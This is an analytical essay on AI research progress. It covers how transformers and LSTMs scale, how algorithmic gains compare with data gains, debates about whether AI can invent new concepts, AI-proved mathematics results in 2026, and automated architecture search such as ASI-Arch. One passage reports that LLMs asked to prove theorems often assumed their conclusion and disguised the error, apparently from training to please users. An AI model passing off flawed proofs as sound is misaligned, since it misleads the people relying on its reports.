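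The transformer's boldest step was to remove recurrence. An LSTM has to finish word 99 before it starts word 100, because it passes a running summary from each word to the next. A transformer in training can process all the words at once, which suits today's chips. Researchers had already used attention to help recurrent networks, and "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) found that attention worked better without recurrence.

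The transformer was therefore a real but small jump in design. It also came from a popular line of research, since attention was already a major success in translation, so it is a poor example of Ruthenis's claim that advances come from neglected work. Deep learning before 2012 is a much better example. Another commenter suggested neural machine translation, which from 2014 quickly overtook elaborate hand-designed systems based on quite different principles.

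### How LSTMs and transformers scale

LSTM language models, like transformers, improved predictably with scale. Hestness and colleagues published power laws for them in December 2017, half a year after the transformer paper. Someone in the same discussion claimed that language models had no scaling laws before the transformer, which is wrong in substance. The important question is whether LSTMs improved more slowly than transformers.

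The early evidence was mixed. Hestness and colleagues found that changing the architecture had little effect on the slope of the curve. In the 2020 study that found the different curves Byrnes cites, Kaplan and colleagues reported that LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers but made poorer use of a long context.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs and transformers by training both at a range of small sizes, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, and tuning the learning rate for each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a moderately low error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models.

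They also built a "retro" transformer without four later refinements, including newer activation functions and a newer way of encoding each word's position. As computation increased, its error fell at almost the same rate as the modern version's. The refinements had lowered the error but barely changed this rate, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers had made error fall faster.

A steeper curve matters more and more as budgets grow. In the scaling-law formula, let b be the exponent for the old method and b′ the larger exponent for the new one. Suppose the old method uses computation C. The new method can match its result with f times less, where

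f(C) = k × C^(1 − b/b′)

and k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the saving is the same at every scale. If b is 0.08 and b′ is 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.2. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the saving in this example would grow by 4.1^0.2, or about 33% a year, even if nobody invented anything after the switch.

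### Dividing up a 22,000-fold gain

This effect may explain a surprisingly large estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, halving it every eight months. Such a large reduction seems to imply a great many inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a small transformer one at a time, or replaced them with older versions, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but the actual reduction from the LSTM to the complete modern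 transformer was only 7.9-fold in that test.

They then extended their curves to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Because gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total. The switch to the transformer, for instance, accounts for a 352-fold gain out of a 3,360-fold total, so its share is log(352)/log(3,360), or 72%.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
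|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Refinements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The gain in the second row came from correcting a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of a larger compute budget into a larger network. In 2022, the Chinchilla researchers found that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The old advice wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones, so this gain also increases with scale. At 10^16 operations, which an H100 can perform in about ten seconds at full speed, the total gain from all the changes might be only 20-fold.

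The exact figures, including the 72%, are not very reliable, though the ranking is more believable. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the result depends on extrapolating a trend across five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, about twice the current figure. Nobody has spent years tuning LSTMs at large scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

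Ho's own estimate is just as uncertain. His model assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and Ho concedes that the true rate of improvement might be as much as nine times slower.

### The gains from better data

Neither study measures much of the improvement in training data, which could change the answer because people improve data in many small ways. They filter out bad pages, pay experts to write examples and use large models to produce text for smaller ones. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most of what people call algorithmic progress to this work, though he saw bigger changes to architectures and optimizers beginning to appear. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reached a similar result by comparing the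 move from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, an open model, with the improvement in public text collections from 2019 to 2025. But Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that model design mattered much less.

Byrnes offers a rough breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a small program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of:

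- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from fitting the software to the chips
- 8× from better data

Byrnes's figures are guesses that multiply to the right number, and he says he has no experience training LLMs. The split is still plausible, and it shows why the choice of test matters. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text. Training on carefully chosen educational material may improve exam scores much more than it improves those predictions. Ho also points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data can explain more easily than a steeper scaling curve.

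The evidence therefore partly supports both sides. One leap seems to have done more to help models learn to predict text efficiently than all the later refinements to the architecture. But steady work on data has contributed a great deal to the wider set of abilities that people pay for, and so have new training methods, which neither study tried to measure in full.

### Abrupt designs and smooth curves

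Kwa also argued against leaps using a graph of the best language models' error over time, where he saw no sudden drop when the transformer arrived. At most, the line became steeper by a factor of less than 2, and even that might come from a change in how the graph's makers measured progress. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem solving. Grace found that improvements in many of these areas also tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over the years, though she warned that her examples probably overstated the usual pace.

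Ruthenis had predicted that a new approach would by default lead to human extinction in under a year. Kwa calculated that if the approach were invented in 2033, after little progress in between, this would require about eight years' worth of progress in one year. He thought it more likely that a somewhat different architecture would appear in 2027, overtake the transformer in 2029 and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. But he gave even odds that the next big architectural innovation would bring a sudden jump in progress instead of a change in its rate.

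He also used Ruthenis's own examples to argue against him. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. People shipped ice from Maine before there were refrigerators, and early refrigerators contaminated the ice with ammonia. In both cases, a new technology replaced one it hadn't developed from, without a sudden large improvement for customers.

Ruthenis proposed an explanation for this pattern. A new approach usually begins as a promising idea that works badly. People tinker with prototypes for years, and everyone else adopts it as soon as it is slightly better than the old approach. Suppose the old method scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while the new one scores 40 and gains 30. After three years both score 130, and users switch. On a graph of the best score, the line becomes three times as steep at that point but doesn't jump. Someone tracking the new method's own scores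 could have seen the change coming three years earlier.

By this point the two men agreed on most of the history. Designs can change abruptly while performance rises smoothly. Ruthenis said he had been talking about designs, and he declined to predict how suddenly AGI would arrive based on cars and refrigerators.

His explanation also suggests that a handover may not be smooth if hardly anyone develops the new method in public, or if the method suddenly gains access to much better hardware. In either case, its first visible result may already be far ahead. AlexNet's sudden win in 2012 followed the move to graphics chips. Alexander pointed out that a method that overtakes the transformer could run at large scale from the start in existing data centres. A larger jump than in 2017 is therefore possible.

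### What follows for the forecasts

This history gives the sufficiency claim some support. Since 2017, no other change to the architecture has improved training efficiency nearly as much as the transformer did, yet AI has improved enormously. The claim's second premise, that inventions keep coming, may therefore be easier to satisfy than it seemed.

But it also makes their trend more dependent on computation. If much of the measured improvement in algorithms is really the transformer's advantage growing with scale, then slower growth in computing budgets would slow algorithmic progress too. A forecaster who multiplies the growth in computation by the measured improvement in algorithms may count some of the same growth twice. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers rises by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but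 stays at a constant factor of 2 when compared with ordinary transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that, for automated research, a sudden improvement in algorithms might not bring gains until developers have built up the computation to use it.

The important fact for the order claim is that it took little computation to show that the transformer worked. OpenAI estimates that the original training run used about 7.7 × 10^18 operations, which a single H100 could do in a little over two hours at full speed. Several of the transformer's parts already existed. An AI system that could combine known parts, drop one that everyone considered essential and test the result would not need much computation to find an invention of that kind. The speedrun suggests that such tinkering can achieve a lot, although no contestant had reason to abandon the transformer.

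The next architecture may be harder to recognise than the transformer was. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some designs could do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. We know about the transformer partly because its advantage showed early, and a design without that property may have gone unused for years. To find it, people or AI would have to pay for large experiments on ideas that do poorly in small tests, or understand learning well enough to predict which of those ideas will improve with scale.

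Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the correction of its scaling rules, the field has improved the core learning algorithm less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach allows, which fits his forecast of a short path from a new paradigm to superintelligence. He calls the analogy weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence about timing, because this small improvement still took the field about eight years to find. The smooth transitions in Kwa's examples also support Greenblatt's objection that inefficient versions of brain-like AI would come first.

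## Whether skill at known problems extends to new concepts

The transformer was mostly a new combination of known parts, plus the decision to leave out recurrence. AI systems are already very good at combining known ideas. Skill at existing problems may be nearly enough to find the next architecture if it is the same kind of invention, but may help little if it depends on a concept that nobody has yet. In 2026 mathematics became the best place to study whether such skill extends to new concepts, because AI systems proved a long series of results that people had tried and failed to prove, and experts examined how they did it.

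### From familiar tasks to novel ones

In his debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen tried to spell out an argument that he thinks many people rely on without stating. According to this argument, AI systems may still do much worse on truly novel tasks, but current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because the range of things AI can do keeps growing. He asked what justifies that conclusion, since most of the successes so far came on tasks for which people already had the concepts.

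He distinguishes copying an idea from arriving at it independently, which he calls getting it "originarily". The idea doesn't have to be new to the world, so someone who reinvents a known theorem without having seen it has still originated it. He thinks young children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and attach the word afterwards, whereas LLMs get most of their concepts from text that people wrote.

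In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he described an LLM's concepts as fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways but can't reshape them to fit a new setting, so it will miss some analogies that people would see. We can assume that a person who talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would recognise its structures in an unfamiliar problem. He warned against assuming the same of LLMs. Their fluency is much weaker evidence of understanding because developers train them on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by the data.

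Benson-Tilsen thinks that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found a lot of them while people have found few. Evolution tested whole lives, so natural selection could favour a genetic change that improved thinking even if the benefit came only after 20 years. AI training mostly optimizes performance on single short tasks, and developers learn mainly from small training runs because they can afford few large ones. He therefore expects AI to be lopsided, with its greatest strengths wherever feedback comes quickly, and Demski agrees.

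But evolution found these ideas without understanding any of them, so developers might find them by blind search. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would happen soon. A simulated evolution would need many generations in sequence, and the shortcuts that made it feasible might remove whatever made real evolution succeed. Kokotajlo pointed out that animal breeders got good results without knowing genetics. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start with animals that already have a great deal of useful variation from evolution, and that AI developers have no equivalent.

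That reply is weaker now than when he wrote it. Reinforcement learning on LLMs starts from a model that has absorbed a large part of what people have written, so training has many ideas to select from. But he also objects that this writing mostly leaves out the process of discovery. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and omit the false starts and the half-formed ideas they dropped after a minute. A few, such as Pólya and Hadamard, wrote about how they think, but he considers them exceptions.

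### Demski's ceilings and closures

Demski replies that each training method has a different limit. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities. Human feedback raises that limit to what people can judge, because they can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. In practice the limit is somewhat lower, since raters often work quickly and the model learns their standards imperfectly.

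Training with verifiable rewards raises the limit on a model's skill again, to whatever an automatic check can confirm, which may be far beyond human ability. It also partly addresses the objection that training data lacks false starts, because a model that attempts a problem a thousand times produces many of its own.

Benson-Tilsen compares recent progress to water rising behind a dam because someone opened another dam upstream. The upstream dam held the stock of human writing and is now fully open, so past progress gives little reason to expect another such rise. Verifiable rewards are a second, narrower source of progress. One contributor to *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?* noted that they work directly only on problems with a checkable answer, and that it was unclear in 2024 how far the gains would spread.

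An audience member at the live debate suggested that LLMs might eventually reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows logically from what people already know. Demski adds an "inductive closure", which also includes general patterns one could infer from known examples. A system could alternate between deduction and induction, drawing conclusions from the patterns it finds and then looking for patterns in those conclusions.

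His evidence for the inductive part is an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, known as "connecting the dots". They trained LLMs on inputs and outputs of a Python function, called only f, without showing them its code. Afterwards, the models could sometimes write the code. For instance, if the examples included f(2) = 7 and f(5) = 16, a model might state that f multiplies by 3 and adds 1, although no training document said so.

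Benson-Tilsen replied that the models already had the elements they needed and only learned to name them. He is right, but science often works the same way. Geometers had studied the ellipse for nearly two thousand years before Kepler recognised it in the orbit of Mars. Demski complains that critics keep treating whatever AI hasn't yet done as the essential part of creativity. He thinks current models are slightly creative and larger ones will be more so.

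Whether a new paradigm lies inside either closure is a poor guide to whether AI will find it. Every provable theorem, including those nobody will ever prove, lies in the deductive closure of the axioms. If a proof takes 30 steps, with 20 sensible moves at each, there are 20^30, or about 10^39, sequences to consider. A new concept that lets the prover do ten steps' work in one can make the theorem possible to find, even though it was already in the closure. The proof then takes three steps, and with 20 moves still available at each, there are only 8,000 sequences to consider.

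The transformer's success, by contrast, was outside the deductive closure of what people knew in 2016, because nothing they knew implied that attention would work better without recurrence. Researchers had to train the network to find out. The inductive closure might have contained a good guess, since attention had already helped translation and reading one word at a time used chips inefficiently. An AI system that can run experiments isn't confined to existing knowledge, but it needs to guess well enough to succeed within the number of experiments it can run.

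Byrnes's missing algorithm may be harder to guess, even if the neuroscience literature contains all the clues, which would put the algorithm inside the inductive closure.

### Do new concepts differ in kind?

In 2024, commenters on an online forum argued about whether good results on AI engineering tasks are evidence of an ability to develop new paradigms. One thought the distinction between old and new concepts would not hold up, just as many earlier claims about what LLMs could never do had proved wrong within a year or two. He asked whether novelty was all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, and how anyone would measure progress toward it.

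His critics answered that a run of surprises doesn't support a forecast as specific as AGI within two or three years. One of them said that a search engine that produces a good poem after a few keystrokes looks like an enormous advance in intelligence if you ignore that a person wrote the poem.

Novelty seems to be a matter of degree, since ideas range from a tweak to a replacement for gradient descent, but AI won't necessarily move along that scale at a steady rate. Benson-Tilsen pictures each new idea as an extra dimension in the space of designs. Better engineering moves a design further along the known dimensions, but the returns eventually diminish until someone finds a new one.

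Toby Ord calls generalising into a new dimension "hyperpolation". Interpolation estimates values between known points, and extrapolation estimates values beyond them in the same direction. Hyperpolation estimates values off the line or surface that contains all the data. Suppose we know that a quantity equals x² everywhere on the line y = 0 and want its value elsewhere on the plane. The formulas x² + y² and x² − y² both fit every observation, so more data from the line would never help us choose between them. But if we have reason to think that the quantity depends only on distance from the origin, x² + y² is the answer.

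A system can therefore hyperpolate if it knows which principles to trust, such as symmetry or simplicity. LLMs may have learned many such principles from human science. In architecture research, a system can also test its guess, which in this example means measuring a single point off the line.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 games test something close to what Benson-Tilsen calls originary learning, though on a small scale. They are interactive and come without instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score it had measured for a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

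GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of what the model had already learned. Both results are evidence on the sufficiency claim, since it allows tools for storing notes.

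The rapid rise is evidence against the view that LLMs can use only rules they have copied. It is weaker evidence that they could invent a learning paradigm, because the designers made each game so that a person could work out its rules quickly, and every game has a definite way to win. Developers can also train models on similar games, as they do for other benchmarks.

### What AI systems have proved

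OpenAI's first big claim in this area was a mistake. In October 2025, its researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

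By May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a kind of square grid. Each time the number of points doubles, the number of these pairs per point rises, but by a percentage that shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements in which the rise stays at about 1% per doubling, so the number of pairs grows like n^(1+δ), with δ about 0.014 (2^0.014 is roughly 1.01).

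Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a special procedure for searching proof strategies. The result is therefore evidence about general reasoning models, not just specialised systems like AlphaZero.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a larger batch of results, from an early version of Astra, on subjects such as sphere packing and error-correcting codes. The company put the cost of finding the ten solutions at about $2,000. It said the model had produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the papers. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize, followed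 in September. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 problems, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*.

Later that month OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns logical formulas whose variables can each be true or false, so n variables have 2^n combinations, or about 1.27 × 10^30 for 100 variables. Some methods avoid trying them all, but under the hypothesis the time needed to solve the hardest formulas still grows exponentially with n. Researchers have assumed it is true in hundreds of papers (Infobae, *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática*, 2026). Anthropic published its own disproof within hours, and said that a Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

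In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of a 1979 conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. Its standard example compares two ways of turning a grid of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large grids efficiently, but nobody has found an efficient method for permanents, and the conjecture implies that none exists in the usual model of arithmetic computation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proofs and nine more OpenAI papers that appeared the next day.

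Some of these results have been checked more than others. Many come with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

| Result | Computer check in Lean | Check by outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | – | Nine mathematicians verified it |
| Ten results (August) | Complete, with no unproved steps | Specialists have examined some of the work |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Passed, but the Lean proof differs from the paper | Mathematicians think the result is correct |
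| Exponential time hypothesis (October) | Passed, for a slightly weaker result than the paper's | Review under way |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (October) | – | Five physicists are reviewing the unpublished proof |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | Anthropic's version passed three independent checkers | No full review reported |

The 722 papers belong in more than one row. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that many have Lean proofs and that OpenAI acknowledged the others could contain errors.

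The computer check confirms that the Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they care about. In Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology made this point about the October disproof, though he expected the proof to survive. Human checking mattered for the Navier–Stokes result, where a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

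The Lean version of the exponential time hypothesis result proves a weaker bound on running time than the paper does, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* says that it still refutes the hypothesis. Two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are leading a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they warned against treating their participation as certification. The 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof remains a claim until outsiders can read it.

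In 2025, Demski found that LLMs asked to prove a new theorem usually assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. He suspected that the cause was training to please the user, not a basic lack of ability. Lean would reject a proof with that flaw, so the successes of 2026 address his worry and support his diagnosis, even without the unreviewed results.

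### Where the ideas came from

Bloom explained that people had missed the unit-distance result because finding it required someone to work on the problem seriously, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving the construction into algebraic number theory, and know a specialised part of that subject. Few people met all four conditions, but the model did. Mathematicians had thought it far-fetched to apply these tools to plane geometry, and the natural way to apply them, taking larger and larger pieces of one number system, only gives Erdős's old bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step.

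This counts against Benson-Tilsen's prediction that LLMs would miss analogies well within human reach. At least in mathematics, a model used an analogy that most experts had not considered worth trying. But the number systems were decades old, and Ars Technica (2026) judged that the model had introduced no truly new technique.

Other AI results also draw on earlier ideas. Using 64 copies working in parallel, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took under an hour to produce a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. Bloom called the proof short and elementary and said somebody could have found it in the 1980s. He suspected that people had tried the obvious version, seen it fail and given up, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. He also noted, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, that the proof's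 main ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper that OpenAI failed to cite. Scientific American traced the key step of one Astra result to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary".

Bloom expected AI to solve more problems that need only existing theory and a lot of patience, but thought these were probably a small share of all open problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success before it released the ten August results. A success rate would have to include such failures, which are harder to count than the successes.

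The transformer was mostly a recombination of existing ideas, though critics often dismiss this work as "only" recombination. Testing a new idea may be harder for AI than coming up with it. A proof checker can reject a bad proof with very little compute, so a model can fail thousands of times, whereas each failed architecture may require a large training run.

### Posing a problem and making a concept

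Solving a problem that someone else has stated is only part of research. The mathematician Terence Tao considers problem-solving a means to broader ends. In a lecture on 9 October 2026, he said that further blind optimisation of problem-solving alone was "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He also predicted, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures and settle a few famous ones.

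He objects partly because people understand too little of what the machines produce. He shared a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that called the release of the 722 papers a show of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. He also fears that companies use mathematics mainly to test their models, Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*. The Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

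This is a serious criticism of how the companies do mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI lacks ideas. An AI system could surpass human researchers while explaining itself badly to them. For the sufficiency claim, it matters more whether the ideas help with later problems. Those in the unit-distance proof have. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on it, including one by Bloom, Will Sawin and two colleagues that disproves another well-known conjecture. However, human mathematicians did this follow-up research.

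The November results may be better evidence of AI building on its own ideas. Root.cz reports that many of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. In one paper, the claimed result is that the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25 with the fastest possible method, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. If specialists find that the models developed the framework and carried it from one problem to the next, it would be a new mathematical tool and much harder to dismiss as patient recombination of known ideas. But mathematicians already used tensors to study matrix multiplication, so they will have to work out how much of the framework is new.

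There is some evidence that AI can also pose questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases where algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with little human help. But conjectures are easy to produce in large numbers. Erdős's were valuable because his simple questions turned out to lead to deep mathematics, and others often needed decades to discover how deep it was.

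Ryan Williams's account of his own work shows how closely solving problems and posing them can depend on each other. He spent years trying to refute a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis and failed completely. But when he asked what the failed methods were good for, he found that they could solve several other problems. In the interview quoted by Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, he says that whether the hypothesis is true became almost irrelevant to him, because believing it false gave him good ideas.

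Training with verifiable rewards does not directly encourage a model to develop new concepts. An attempt that fails to prove the stated theorem scores zero, even if it contains the beginnings of a better theorem. Developers could reward a model for results that later prove useful elsewhere, but they would have to wait to see which results did, and it would be hard to tell which early ideas led to them. A model might still learn to develop new concepts from human writing or from long projects in which it sets its own intermediate goals.

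Posing the question may matter less for the order claim than it did in 2017, because finding a better design than the transformer is already a stated problem. Proposed designs can also be tested, though testing is expensive. Finding a replacement for deep learning as a whole might be harder to state as a problem, because the replacement's advantages could first appear in something that nobody currently measures.

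Benson-Tilsen set a higher standard than solving famous problems. He predicted that over the next few years LLMs probably wouldn't come up, on their own, with many concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as the ones humans invent. The proofs of 2026 don't refute that prediction, since a proof can be new without containing a concept that others want to adopt, but the tensor framework might begin to refute it.

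A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. For the transformer, researchers could use text written before 2014, give the model the computing power that laboratories had then, and ask it to improve machine translation. They would have to remove pages edited later and avoid hints such as asking whether a network needs recurrence. Practice problems written after 2014 could also reveal the answer.

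A model that came up with attention and then dropped recurrence would be strong evidence that deep learning can produce comparable inventions. Failure would be harder to interpret, especially for older discoveries. A model trained only on text from before 1905 would have far less to learn from than today's models, and might miss relativity simply because it was weaker.

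## What machines have found when set to design learning systems

Researchers have used computers to design neural networks for about ten years, so there is direct evidence on whether AI could find the transformer's successor. The searches have produced more than a thousand designs that beat a human-designed one in small tests. The strength of this evidence depends on what each search could change, how its developers scored the candidates and how large the test models were.

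*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) follows the researcher Jeff Clune in distinguishing searches for architectures, searches for learning algorithms, and programs that generate their own training environments and data. Most work so far has gone into architectures, which are the easiest to score.

### Architecture search before language models

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to design others. The designer network chose settings such as the number and size of the filters in each layer of an image classifier. Software then trained the classifier and used its accuracy as the designer's reward. The best of 12,800 candidates was about as accurate as the best human designs of the time. This approach became known as neural architecture search.

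The designer network could choose only from options that people had written. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the choosing contributed. On two standard tasks, picking designs at random did about as well as the leading search methods. Much of the apparent success had come from the people who had already narrowed the options to designs that work.

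AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described in 2020, used few human-designed components. It started from empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the result. The system copied the better programs with random changes and scored them on tiny image-classification tasks. It found linear models, then two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, then refinements such as averaging the weights over time. Random search did much worse on the harder tasks because very few random programs learn anything.

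AutoML-Zero could have produced a learning algorithm unrelated to neural networks, but it rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. This slightly supports the idea that deep learning is a natural solution rather than a historical accident. But the tasks were very small, and people had chosen operations, such as matrix multiplication, that suit neural networks.

### How ASI-Arch searched

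Newer searches use LLMs to propose designs, so they no longer need a fixed set of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ASI-Arch, which tried to improve a type of network called linear attention.

In an ordinary transformer, each word looks back at every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. Linear attention replaces this with a memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers S that the network updates at every word, so the work only doubles. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design whose memory changes by this rule:

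S (new) = S + β × (v − S k) kᵀ

Here k and v are the word's key and value, as in ordinary attention, and β sets the strength of the update. The memory currently returns S k for the key k, so the rule corrects the memory by the difference between v and S k. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the memory returns exactly v for k after the update.

The search repeated five steps:

1. An LLM picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and reads summaries of four others. It also gets three notes from a library of about 150, which the researchers drew from about 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes a new design as working code, with its reasons.
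2. A second LLM compares the proposal with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-copies. Other checks look for faults, such as code that lets the model see the words it is supposed to predict.
3. Software trains a small model with the new design, and a debugging agent repairs the code if it crashes. The software stops any run that is less than half as fast as DeltaNet, and it discards designs with a suspiciously low error.
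4. The system calculates a score.
5. Another LLM compares the result with those of closely related designs and records the likely reasons for the difference, which the first LLM can use next time.

The score was

fitness = [g(gain in error) + g(gain on benchmarks) + j] / 3

The function g squeezes each gain into a value between 0 and 1, so one very large gain can't dominate. The last term, j, is an LLM's subjective rating of the design for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance, and it made up one third of the score. The rating had more influence after about 900 experiments, when g had flattened out and further improvements in error or accuracy barely changed the score. The researchers intended this, to keep the search from focusing on one narrow kind of improvement.

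People limited what the LLM could design. They told it to make bold changes, "not just tweaks", but fixed the layer's inputs, outputs and main dimensions. They also ruled out ordinary attention by requiring every design to avoid computation that grows with the square of the text's length.

### What ASI-Arch found

| Stage | Weights | Training text (word fragments) | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
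|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | – |

The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them in the exploration stage. Renting GPUs at $2 an hour, that would cost about $40,000, which many university groups could afford.

In the final test, DeltaNet averaged 51.04% over 14 accuracy benchmarks. Compared with DeltaNet, Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points higher, and FusionGatedFIRNet, the best of the five new designs, scored 0.97 points higher. FusionGatedFIRNet runs several routes side by side, including DeltaNet's memory and filters that mix nearby words. Each route has its own gate, which controls how much of it gets through. Most of the other finalists divide a fixed total among their routes, so raising one route's share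 lowers the others'.

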